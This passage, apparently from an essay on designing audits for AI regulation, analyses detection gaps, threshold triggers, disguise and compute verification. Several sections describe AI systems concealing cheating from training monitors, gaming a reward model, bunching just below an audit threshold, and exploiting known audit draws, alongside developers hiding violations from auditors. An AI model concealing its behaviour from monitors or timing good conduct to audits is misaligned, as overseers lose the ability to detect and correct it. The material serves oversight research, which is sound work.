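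*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) therefore sets a separate detection probability for each thing a person can fake. In one example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Lying about assets costs 0.2 and inflating income costs 0.3, and an applicant who is caught loses another 2. If the lender detects 5% of lies of either kind, the expected costs of lying are 0.3 and 0.4, so the applicant lies about assets. If it detects 40% of both, they rise to 1.0 and 1.1, and the applicant earns the credential.

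Suppose the lender improved detection only for assets. Inflating income would still cost the applicant 0.4, less than applying honestly, so the applicant would lie about income instead. Similarly, if a regulator metered electricity closely but accepted safety test results without checking them, a developer could cheat on the tests. For each violation a developer might choose, the hit rate multiplied by the audit accuracy has to reach the detection probability required for that violation.

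### When violations look like compliance

With no separation, violations and compliant runs produce the same distribution of scores. Every threshold then flags equal shares of both, so a flag gives no information about whether a developer committed a violation. To flag 20% of violations, the regulator must also flag 20% of honest developers, as it would with random audits. The audits can still deter violations because they distinguish a violation from an honest report, even though the scores do not.

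A lack of separation is a much more serious problem in Qazi (2026), *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, which studies networks that pay outsiders to supply services such as data storage or computing. Each provider posts collateral and loses some of it if it fails a check. Honest providers sometimes fail too. Qazi defines the *detection gap* as the probability that a provider fails when it cheats minus the probability that it fails when it complies. If some profitable form of cheating has a gap of zero or less, no penalty based only on passing or failing can deter it, however large, because raising the penalty hurts honest providers at least as much as cheaters.

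When the gap is positive, Qazi divides the gain from cheating by the gap to get a *deterrence ratio*, which is the smallest loss that deters. If cheating gains 1 and raises the chance of failing by 5 percentage points, the provider must stand to lose at least 20. The loss can combine collateral with the future income a provider forgoes when the network demotes it. A provider may face different temptations at different times, so the network has to plan for the one with the highest ratio. Auditing at random half the time halves the gap, which doubles the loss needed.

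The two results are consistent because the detection gap measures the whole procedure, including any audit that follows the signal. In the AI example, honest developers lose nothing from a flag because auditors clear them. The gap is therefore *h* × *a*, which stays positive even if the signal is useless. If the regulator instead fined developers based on flags alone, the gap would shrink to the hit rate minus the false-flag rate. At a separation of one standard deviation, that difference is at most 38%, whatever the threshold. Such fines could not deter a violation with a required detection probability of 80%, whereas perfect follow-up audits could, at a load of 44%.

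Qazi expects the smallest gaps in networks that check computing work by sampling its output. There the gap depends on how much the output of a substitute that takes less computing differs from the output of honest work. Qazi advises these networks to improve their checks before adjusting penalties. A larger penalty can make up for a small gap, but the penalty needed grows without limit as the gap approaches zero.

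### Why audit only beyond a cutoff

Economists studied cutoff rules for audits long before anyone proposed them for AI. Dye (1986), *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, models an employer who sees a worker's output and can then pay to learn more about what the worker did. Dye finds that in a variety of settings, the best policy is to investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level, even though the employer could investigate at random. Low output in this model corresponds to a high mismatch score.

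Dye's conclusion seems to contradict the work on costly state verification, in which random checks beat deterministic ones. The results differ because the audits respond to different things. A borrower chooses what income to report, so if the lender never checks some reports, the borrower can choose one of them. A worker who slacks off can't choose the resulting output, which also depends on luck. The worker already can't be sure whether an investigation will follow, so the employer gains nothing by randomizing. It does better to investigate where the evidence against the worker is strongest.

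Investigations can vary in intensity. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* models an employer who chooses how much to spend on monitoring after seeing the outcome. It finds that the employer should spend less when the outcome is better, provided that extra spending yields diminishing returns. An AI regulator could similarly send a level-1 audit to a report with a middling score and a level-2 audit to one with a high score.

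Very low scores may be as suspicious as very high ones. Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, argues for two-tailed investigations, which examine both unusually high and unusually low results. A developer that invented its computing figure by working backwards from the electricity bill would produce a mismatch close to zero, which honest records rarely achieve. The regulator should then flag scores at both extremes. Ranking scores by likelihood ratio does this automatically, because it orders them by how strongly they indicate a violation rather than by their size.

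### What an outside signal adds

Tax authorities often know something about a taxpayer that isn't on the return. In *Auditing with Signals* (1999, published in *Economica* in 2002), Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo study how to use such knowledge when choosing whom to audit. In their model, the authority sets its audit rule before taxpayers file. It has free access to a signal that is correlated with taxpayers' true income and that they can't influence.

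A tax authority that sees only tax returns does best to audit low reported incomes. High earners can then report the lowest income that avoids an audit, and they escape the most tax, which economists call a regressive bias. Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo find that signals of income can reverse this bias, so that enforcement falls more heavily on high earners, because a low report is more suspicious from someone who appears rich. By the same logic, a report of modest computing use deserves more attention from an auditor if the developer has a very large data centre. However, the authority in their model aims to raise revenue and tolerates evasion that would cost too much to stop, so its audit rule is not designed to deter every violation.

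Menichini and Simmons (2008), in *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad*, study a signal that costs money. A lender finances a project and can pay for a signal, such as a credit rating, before the borrower reports whether income was high or low. If the rating is worth buying, the lender's best policy is to audit every report of low income that follows a good rating and none that follow a bad one, rather than to audit at random. A conflict between the report and the signal triggers the audit, much like the mismatch between reported computing and electricity. If the signal is free, some policies with random audits cost the lender no more than this one.

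A signal unrelated to the borrower's income is never worth buying, and a weak one is worth buying only if it is cheap compared with an audit. The AI regulator faces a similar choice about whether to pay for electricity metering. At a separation of one standard deviation and a required detection probability of 20%, the electricity score saves 167 perfect audits per 1,000 runs. If each audit costs $1 million, metering is worth up to about $167,000 per run. If violations shifted the score by only half a standard deviation, it would save 110 audits, and metering would be worth up to about $110,000 per run.

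*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) compares a tax authority that ignores data about firms, such as payroll or the kinds of expenses they claim, with one that uses truthful data to decide where to audit. Both have the same budget, which is too small to deter all evasion. Truthful data can't make the authority worse off, because the authority can ignore them.

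The benefit of the data varies widely. In a simple example with two kinds of firm, the data cut uncollected tax from 0.32 to 0.095, or 70%. In a calibrated illustration with three kinds, they cut it only from 0.151 to 0.140, or about 7%. Even with truthful data, audits in Hämäläinen and colleagues' model remain partly random. The data determine which reports are open to audit, and the authority audits those reports with the lowest probability that deters evasion, which is 50% if the penalty is twice the evaded tax.

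## When developers can avoid looking suspicious

The analysis so far assumes that each kind of violation produces a fixed distribution of scores. But a developer can often lower its score by choosing a violation that the regulator's signals barely detect, or by paying to make a more visible one look ordinary. A trigger that would deter every undisguised violation may then fail to deter any developer.

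### The least visible violation that still pays

Suppose a developer can break a rule in several ways. Each way *i* brings a gain *g*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ to disguise. The trigger flags it with probability *h*ᵢ, and auditors who examine it find the violation with probability *a*ᵢ. The developer pays for the disguise whether or not anyone catches it, so the violation is worth *g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*L* on average. If the regulator audits only flagged cases, a risk-neutral developer complies when

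*h*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ ≥ (*g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *L*  for every available way *i*.

If one way of breaking the rules fails this test, the developer uses it, and better detection of the others doesn't help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's loan applicant switched between two different lies. A developer can also switch to a version of the same lie that is harder to spot.

In the electricity example, suppose that compliant runs still score 40 on average, an undisguised violation scores 60, and the regulator audits every report scoring 58.4 or more. The developer gains 20 from a violation and loses 100 if caught, and auditors detect every violation in the runs they audit. The costs of disguise are invented for this example.

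| Version of the violation | Cost of disguise | Hit rate | Expected loss if audited on flags | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise (average score 60) | 0 | 56% | 56 | −36 |
| Partial disguise (average score 50) | 3 | 20% | 20 | −3 |
| Full disguise (average score 40, like compliance) | 8 | 3.3% | 3.3 | +8.7 |

The trigger easily deters the undisguised violation and barely deters the partly disguised one. But the fully disguised violation is profitable even after the disguise, which costs 8, so the developer breaks the rule. If the full disguise cost 17 or more, that violation would no longer be profitable, and the trigger would be enough to deter all three versions.

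A regulator could easily overestimate this trigger's hit rate, because it would probably base the estimate on known violations, which are mostly the ones that somebody noticed. If those were undisguised, the estimate would be 56%, almost three times the rate needed for deterrence, but the violations that developers chose raised a flag only 3.3% of the time.

The full disguise makes a violator look the same as an honest developer, so the regulator can't flag it more often. The hit rate drops to zero if a developer can always keep its score below the threshold, or if the violation leaves no trace in the signal. No penalty can then make the expected loss positive, so triggered audits never deter the violation. The usual remedy is a random floor, a minimum rate of random audits among unflagged cases.

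*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a similar condition for AI systems in training. In its model, a system can work honestly, cheat openly or conceal its cheating, and a monitor penalises the cheating it detects. The system does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly whenever the penalty it avoids exceeds the cost of concealment. In the notation used here, if audits are perfect, that condition is *L* × (*h* for the open version − *h* for the concealed one) > *c*. The full disguise in the table easily meets this condition, since it costs 8 and avoids an expected loss of about 53.

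When concealed cheating replaces open cheating in this model, the monitor may flag fewer cases, which can make the penalty appear to have worked. Similarly, if flags fell after a regulator introduced a trigger, it could not tell from that alone whether violations had become less common or better concealed. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor with an independent one that is not used in training and is better at detecting concealed cheating. A regulator could make a similar comparison by auditing some unflagged cases.

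Hochberg also finds that the penalty restores honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve, because honest work is well rewarded there. The system resorts to concealment on tasks where honest work is likely to fail. Something similar may hold for companies. A developer whose model would probably pass a safety test has little to gain from faking the result, so the developers most willing to spend resources on concealment may be those whose models would fail.

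### When the developer knows the audit dates

One way a developer can avoid looking suspicious is to behave well only when the regulator is watching. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its system every six months for six years, in 12 rounds numbered 0 to 11. The setting is loosely based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

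The benchmark has five audit policies. In the first, the auditor checks the report once, in round 5. In the second, it checks periodically, in rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11. In the third, it checks four randomly chosen rounds. In the fourth, it follows the periodic schedule and rejects any report based on fewer than 500 people. In the fifth, suspicion-based escalation, the auditor plans checks for rounds 4 and 8. If a check finds a gap of more than 4 percentage points between the reported and true figures, the auditor checks every later round.

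Burnat and Davidson measure the misreporting that escapes audit by multiplying the gap between the reported and true figures in each unaudited round by the number of people the report covers, then adding up the results. The table compares a company that always overstates its figure by 5 points with one that does so only in rounds it knows will not be audited.

| Audit policy | Constant misreport: round detected | Constant misreport: unaudited exposure | Honest on known dates: round detected | Honest on known dates: unaudited exposure |
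|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | 5.0 | 550 | never | 550 |
| Periodic | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Random dates, published in advance | 1.3 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Periodic with minimum sample | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Suspicion-based escalation | 4.0 | 200 | never | 500 |

Against the constant misreport, escalation takes longer than periodic audits to find the problem but halves the unaudited exposure because it audits more. The auditor finds the gap in the round 4 check and examines all eight rounds from then on, compared with four under the periodic policy. The company in the simulation keeps misreporting even after an audit exposes it, so every extra audit reduces the exposure.

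The company that knows the dates reports honestly in rounds 4 and 8, so escalation never begins. It misreports in the other ten rounds, and the exposure rises to 500, which is worse than under periodic audits. Escalation requires only two checks when companies are honest, but planning so few checks also leaves more rounds in which a company can safely misreport.

Choosing audit dates at random doesn't help if the auditor publishes them. When the auditor keeps them private, it detects the misreporting in all 30 runs. A company that misreports constantly is caught in round 1.3 on average. A company that guesses four audit dates and reports honestly on those dates is caught in round 2.1 on average. It misreports in the other eight of the 12 rounds, so it escapes only if all four audits fall on the dates it guessed, a chance of 1 in 495.

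A more cautious company would be harder to catch. If it misreported in just one round, four secret audits would have a one-in-three chance of catching it. That chance deters the misreport only if the company would gain at most a third of what it would lose if caught. The perfect detection record therefore depends partly on how often the simulated companies misreport.

Burnat and Davidson did not test escalation with secret starting dates. Secrecy would at least have prevented the company from timing its honest reports around those dates.

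The benchmark's data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the parameters to bring out the behaviour they wanted to study. The auditor also knows the true figure exactly. The companies have no payoffs and follow fixed strategies, and the benchmark doesn't compute an equilibrium. It can show that a known schedule leaves room for undetected misreporting, but not that a real company would find misreporting worthwhile. Field evidence is more informative on that point. In an experiment in Chilean fish markets, for example, sellers adapted to predictable inspections.

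Joshua Gans and Richard Holden address the underlying theory in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out that research on random audits of AI systems usually assumes that the system can't see which cases are drawn for audit. In their constructed simulation, auditors check 20% of cases, and a system that knows which ones attempts a violation in 79% of all cases without an audit ever finding one. Sealed draws are meant to prevent this.

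The value of a violation can depend on when the developer has to hide it. Suppose a violation is worth 20 to a developer if it pays nothing for concealment, the regulator audits 20% of runs at random, and the developer can pay 8 to hide a violation from auditors completely. If it has to pay before it knows which runs the regulator will audit, the violation is worth 20 − 8 = 12. If it can wait for the audit notice, it pays only one time in five, or 1.6 on average, and the violation is worth 20 − 1.6 = 18.4. Advance notice lowers the average cost of concealment because the developer no longer has to hide violations that nobody would have examined.

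### Staying just below the threshold

A developer that knows the threshold and can predict its score only needs to score slightly less than 58.4 to avoid looking suspicious, even if that score is not typical of honest developers. Economists call the resulting cluster of cases just below a threshold *bunching*. They have found it among taxpayers near points where the tax rate changes, and among firms near thresholds for stricter enforcement.

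In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for bunching in an experiment with AI models, citing Gans and Holden for the idea that predictable audit rules encourage bunching. The experiment also compared random audits with targeted ones, and frequent small fines with rare large ones.

The audited system was a language model with about 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In training, it wrote answers to prompts, a second model called the *reward model* scored them, and high-scoring answers were made more likely. The reward model scored quality imperfectly, so the language model could also raise its score without improving its answers. Wang and colleagues call the part of the score that quality doesn't support *rent*. They measured true quality using two stronger reward models.

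An audit replaced an answer's score with the stronger models' assessment and imposed a fine if the rent exceeded a tolerance. Random audits checked 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with fine rates of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the audit probability multiplied by the fine rate was always 1. Under the deterrence condition, a risk-neutral offender would respond the same way to all three. Targeted audits used the same fine rate as the 5% random audits and examined an answer whenever the main reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from a different family did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of answers from the model before this stage of training.

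They trained three copies of the model under each of these conditions. Two other AI models then compared the final answers with those from before training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Audit condition | Share of answers audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% |
| Random, large fine | 2% | 67.2% |
| Random, medium fine | 5% | 70.9% |
| Random, small fine | 20% | 71.4% |
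| Targeted, medium fine | 8.2% | 73.1% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the training method, because a few heavily fined answers can dominate an update to the model. A company's managers don't learn from fines this way, so the result is weak evidence about how developers would respond to rare but severe penalties.

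Per thousand audits, random audits at the 5% rate raised the win rate by 0.28 percentage points and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. This is a surprisingly good result for random audits, since a regulator with an informative trigger needs many fewer audits. However, the trigger in this experiment drifted as training changed the model. The two reward models disagreed more often, so the targeted audits examined 8.2% of answers instead of the intended 5%.

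The comparison also depends on the rate of random auditing. Auditing 20% of answers at random took 2.4 times as many audits as targeting and produced a lower win rate. Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial audit scheme in the experiment, but their lead over random audits at the 5% rate was only 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3. The experiment suggests that a trigger calibrated on old behaviour can require more audits once behaviour changes, but it doesn't show that targeting is useless.

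To test for bunching, Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside a narrow window below the targeted threshold, then compared the curve's prediction for the window with the actual number of scores there. Under targeted audits, the window held 3.7% more answers than predicted, with an interval of 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. The share of answers audited rose during training, so the model hadn't learned to avoid targeted audits on a large scale.

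Wang and colleagues call this a first sign of bunching. A company might do it far more deliberately, since it can read a published rule and calculate where to stop, whereas the model had to find the threshold by trial and error. But a company's managers might be more cautious than a model in training. The experiment can't show which of these differences would matter more.

A regulator could use the same test on its own data. Among 1,000 honest runs in the electricity example, about 22 should score between 56 and 58.4. If 45 did, some developers would probably be deliberately keeping their scores below the threshold. The regulator still wouldn't know which ones. It also wouldn't know whether they were hiding anything, because an honest developer that finds audits expensive has the same reason to stay below the threshold.

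### Making the audit less likely to succeed

Avoiding a flag lowers the hit rate. A developer can also lower the audit accuracy by arranging its operations so that auditors who come are less likely to find a violation. This *disguise* also weakens random audits, because their detection probability is proportional to the audit accuracy.

*Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) studies this choice for polluting firms. Heyes mentions firms that maintain "sanitised areas" to show inspectors, and suggests that a firm might buy extra land to keep monitoring equipment at a distance. One large US chemical company fought the Environmental Protection Agency's use of aerial photography in a case that reached the Supreme Court.

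The firm in Heyes's model decides how much to spend on preventing violations and how much on being hard to inspect. It minimises the sum of this spending and the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probabilities that a violation occurs, that an inspection takes place, and that the inspection uncovers the violation. Spending on prevention makes a violation less likely, and spending on being hard to inspect makes an inspection less likely to uncover one.

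More frequent audits give a developer that breaks the rule a reason to spend more on making them less accurate. Suppose a regulator audits 25% of runs, each audit has an 80% chance of catching a violation, and the developer loses 100 if caught. Its expected loss per run is 20. Cutting the chance of detection to 40% reduces that to 10, a saving of 10. If the regulator audits 50% of runs instead, the same cut saves 20, so the developer is willing to pay twice as much for it. Doubling the loss if caught has the same effect.

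How much this undermines enforcement depends on how well additional concealment works. Heyes's model implies that if each extra dollar spent on concealment cuts the chance of discovery by the same percentage, concealment fully offsets the extra inspections and the firm takes no more care than before. If each dollar cuts the chance by a larger percentage than the last, the firm takes less care, so more inspections or higher fines increase pollution. If the percentage shrinks with each dollar, more inspections still help, but less than they would if the firm couldn't conceal anything. Heyes saw no particular reason to rule out the case where stricter enforcement increases pollution, but the model doesn't show how common this is.

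More thorough inspections always help in the model, because they catch more violations and make concealment less worthwhile, so the firm shifts spending towards prevention. This relies on Heyes's assumption that an extra dollar of concealment achieves less against a thorough inspection than against a superficial one. That seems plausible for AI audits that examine original logs rather than a developer's summary of them, though a developer with complete control of the logs might defeat either kind of audit.

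Heyes also argues that the early results of a reform can be misleading. A firm can take more care almost immediately, but it may not be able to change how easy its plant is to inspect until it replaces equipment. More frequent inspections then look most effective at the start and become less effective as firms make their plants harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections become more effective over time. A regulator that judged audit programmes by their first year could therefore choose the wrong one.

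In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, a company can make audits less accurate by sampling fewer people, because the auditor allows for sampling error. For a reported figure of 50%, the auditor tolerates a discrepancy of about 3 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and almost 10 with a sample of 100. A company that reduces its sample to 100 can therefore overstate its figure by 5 points without any audit establishing a violation.

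Under suspicion-based escalation, the auditor checks this company in eight of the 12 rounds because the gap exceeds 4 points, but the gap is within the tolerance every time. In the deterrence condition, the hit rate is therefore high and the audit accuracy is zero. Under the policy that requires at least 500 people, the auditor rejects the report at the first audit. The auditor would also reject an honest report from a company with too few users to supply a larger sample, so the regulator would need a way to distinguish the two.

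### What disguise costs

Disguising a violation usually reduces the developer's gain from it, which weakens the case against triggers. In the table of disguises above, the developer with a fully disguised violation gains 20 but has to spend 8 to look like other developers. Its net gain is 12, so a detection probability of 12% is enough to deter it.

The regulator can reach that level with flags alone by lowering the threshold from 58.4 to about 51.8. It then flags 12% of both honest runs and fully disguised violations, while less disguised violations remain unprofitable. This requires 120 audits per 1,000 runs. Purely random audits would require 200, because developers would have no reason to spend anything on their score and a violation would still gain them the full 20. The trigger therefore requires 80 fewer audits, even though it can't distinguish the violation a developer would choose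 from honest work.

With perfect audits, the trigger reduces the share of all cases audited by *c* / *L*, where *c* is the cost of looking like an honest developer. If that cost is zero, the trigger saves nothing. This assumes that the developer can do no better than look honest. A developer that can keep every score below the threshold faces no audits, so flags alone deter it only if keeping its scores low costs at least as much as it gains from the violation.

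Disguise may also get cheaper. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm that can redesign its conduct in response. If the firm can also use AI to reduce the cost of redesign, the threshold for deterrence rises. AI developers are unusually well placed to benefit from such tools, so a regulator shouldn't assume that disguise will stay expensive.

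Jin and colleagues also warn that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, the false-flag rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. In the example, if the regulator lowers its threshold to 51.8 but still has staff for only 33 audits, auditors can examine about 28% of the 120 flagged runs. A fully disguised violation then faces the same 3.3% chance of an audit as before, while the chance for an undisguised one falls from 56% to about 22%.

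## Warning signs available for AI developers

Besides the mismatch between reported computing and electricity use, a regulator could collect signals from satellite images, chips, network cables, safety reports and employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what developers declare about their large-scale computing and checking that they have declared all of it.

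Much of the research on these signals concerns treaties between rival states, so it assumes a violator with a government's resources for concealment. A regulator checking companies on its own territory would usually have an easier job. Baker and colleagues noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Until someone builds them, nobody can measure how often they miss violations or flag honest developers in real use.

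### Undeclared facilities

Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI data centres, identifies them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that such features make facilities mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide them. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

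The main clue to a facility of that size is its cooling. It fits on about 2,000 square metres but may need an array of cooling towers, which small buildings rarely have. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

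The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every facility in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-positive rate for it, so a regulator can't tell from their figures how many ordinary buildings it would have to inspect.

Four misses are also weak evidence about small facilities. A classifier that could detect half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But concealment raises the limit, and they think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,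 though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because its consumption is high and nearly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, about as much as 75,000 H100-equivalents would draw.

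For large facilities, these look-alikes needn't be a serious problem, because there are few enough candidates to check individually. A 2023 study estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and described this as probably too low. It also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity. Parshall's hidden 16-chip sites are in this smaller size range, where little would trigger an audit, so inspectors have to sample at random.

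Sales records provide a rough check on the total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further work could trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden facilities of 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI also told readers of its catalogue, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

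A developer could break some rules, such as a restriction on research into better training methods, with very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher considers computing on that scale effectively undetectable.

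### Chips that leave their declared location

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator can start counting them at the factory. Tracking is also useful when a developer spreads a training run across many sites that are each too small to notice.

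The simplest way to track chips is a registry backed by inspectors, who count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to watch for removals. A chip could also confirm its location remotely by replying to messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network congestion also delays messages.

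Counting chips on site or checking them remotely could reveal that some have been diverted to another site or country. But a chip may also be missing because it failed, its owner sent it for repair, or someone switched it off. Remote checks also rely on each chip's cryptographic key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could imitate the chip from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect remote checks to require more secure chips, whereas inspectors could start counting immediately.

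### What declared chips are doing

A chip can be where the registry lists it and still be running a job that its owner hasn't reported. One way to check is *compute accounting*, in which the developer logs everything its chips do and the regulator verifies the entries. The developer passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, if verified entries cover 95% of a year's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 chips, the remainder is equivalent to 500 chips running all year. Some of that will be maintenance, idle time and crashed jobs, and the regulator has to decide how much unverified time to accept.

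Power meters provide an independent estimate of the total. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with this estimate, but they list predicting how much power a given job should draw as an unsolved problem. The electricity score in the running example assumes that this problem has been solved.

Identifying the type of job is harder still. A regulator might want to know whether chips that supposedly answer users' requests are training a new model. Scher and Thiergart think classifying jobs by power use alone would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state tried to mislead the classifier. It could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then measure jobs whose type they knew. Permitted jobs with patterns of power use similar to those of prohibited jobs would remain the main source of false flags.

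They find a different approach especially promising: restricting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other, but their link to the outside can carry little more than text. The group can still answer users efficiently, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run spread across many groups. This makes it more expensive to disguise a training run as ordinary service, so by the earlier analysis, a lower probability of detection is enough to deter violations.

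Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, collect much more detail. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that totals such as the amount of training computation reveal too little about whether a developer is following the rules. Cankaya's proposed system records all traffic entering or leaving the monitored servers. Much of this traffic, such as remote logins and file transfers, is unrelated to running AI models, so a tap alone won't identify a violation.

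The system therefore repeats some of the work. As in Karamuk and colleagues' procedure, hashes fix the records in advance. The verifier then picks a random sample, and the developer loads the original data into a secure environment. Trusted computers there check the data against the hashes, run the computation again and compare the results. This would reveal a developer that ran a different model or job from the one it declared.

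A result that the computers can't reproduce doesn't prove a violation, because even a correctly reported computation doesn't always repeat exactly. Computers round numbers as they go, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that fixes the order of operations and obtains identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. Where that is possible, rounding no longer causes false alarms, though hardware faults still can.

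### Faults that look like violations

A mismatch may come from attempted evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the *attribution problem*. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon wreck the arrangement. If it readily accepts malfunction as an explanation, a violator can claim malfunction too, which weakens the deterrent.

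Allowing for honest faults can make a regulator much less likely to detect violations. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of an honest developer's records fail to reproduce because of faults, and the regulator checks 1,000 records. It will find about 10 mismatches on average. To flag honest developers less than 1% of the time, it has to tolerate up to 18. A developer that has also falsified 0.5% of its records will have about 15 mismatches on average, and will exceed 18 only about 18% of the time. If there were no faults, the regulator could flag any developer with a single mismatch, and would catch this one 99% of the time.

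Checking more records recovers most of the loss. With 10,000 records, the regulator can tolerate 124 mismatches and flag fewer than 1% of honest developers, while flagging the dishonest one, which averages 150 mismatches, about 98% of the time. But this works only if the regulator knows the normal fault rate. If honest developers' rates vary between 1% and 1.5%, a developer with 150 mismatches might be falsifying records or might just have worse hardware, and the regulator can't tell which by checking more records.

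Cankaya therefore wants to test the system before anyone relies on it, to learn what typically causes false positives. The two sides would also agree in advance on increasingly intrusive investigative steps that end with a finding of either technical error or malice. Without such a procedure, the attribution problem reduces audit accuracy as well as the hit rate. Auditors may respond to every flag and find every mismatch but still be unable to show that anyone broke a rule.

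### Judgements and omissions in safety reports

Hidden computing uses electricity and chips, and diverted chips are missing from where they are supposed to be. A misleading safety report, however, may leave no physical trace. A developer that ran a test five times and reported only the best result would use the same amount of power as one that reported all five.

Auditors can sometimes find such an omission by comparing the report with the original test logs, or by comparing different versions of the report. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes AI systems that screen code, experiment logs and research documents for signs of a violation, and a regulator could use similar tools to look for inconsistencies. Many inconsistencies will have innocent explanations. A company may discard a test result because the software crashed, or quote results from two versions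 of a model. Public reports also omit material for legitimate reasons. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

A developer's judgement is harder to check than an omission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that one severe form of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It rates some of the supporting claims only "somewhat unlikely". Meter readings couldn't show that the company chose the wrong phrase. If its staff privately believed the risk was higher, the evidence would probably be in their messages or memories.

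In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right to doubt the methods, Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion whether the risk was low or high. The conclusion would then be weak evidence that the risk was low, even if everyone who worked on the report was honest.

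Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. A deeper investigation might resolve some of these doubts, but METR's later work, with much more access, still left room for disagreement. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

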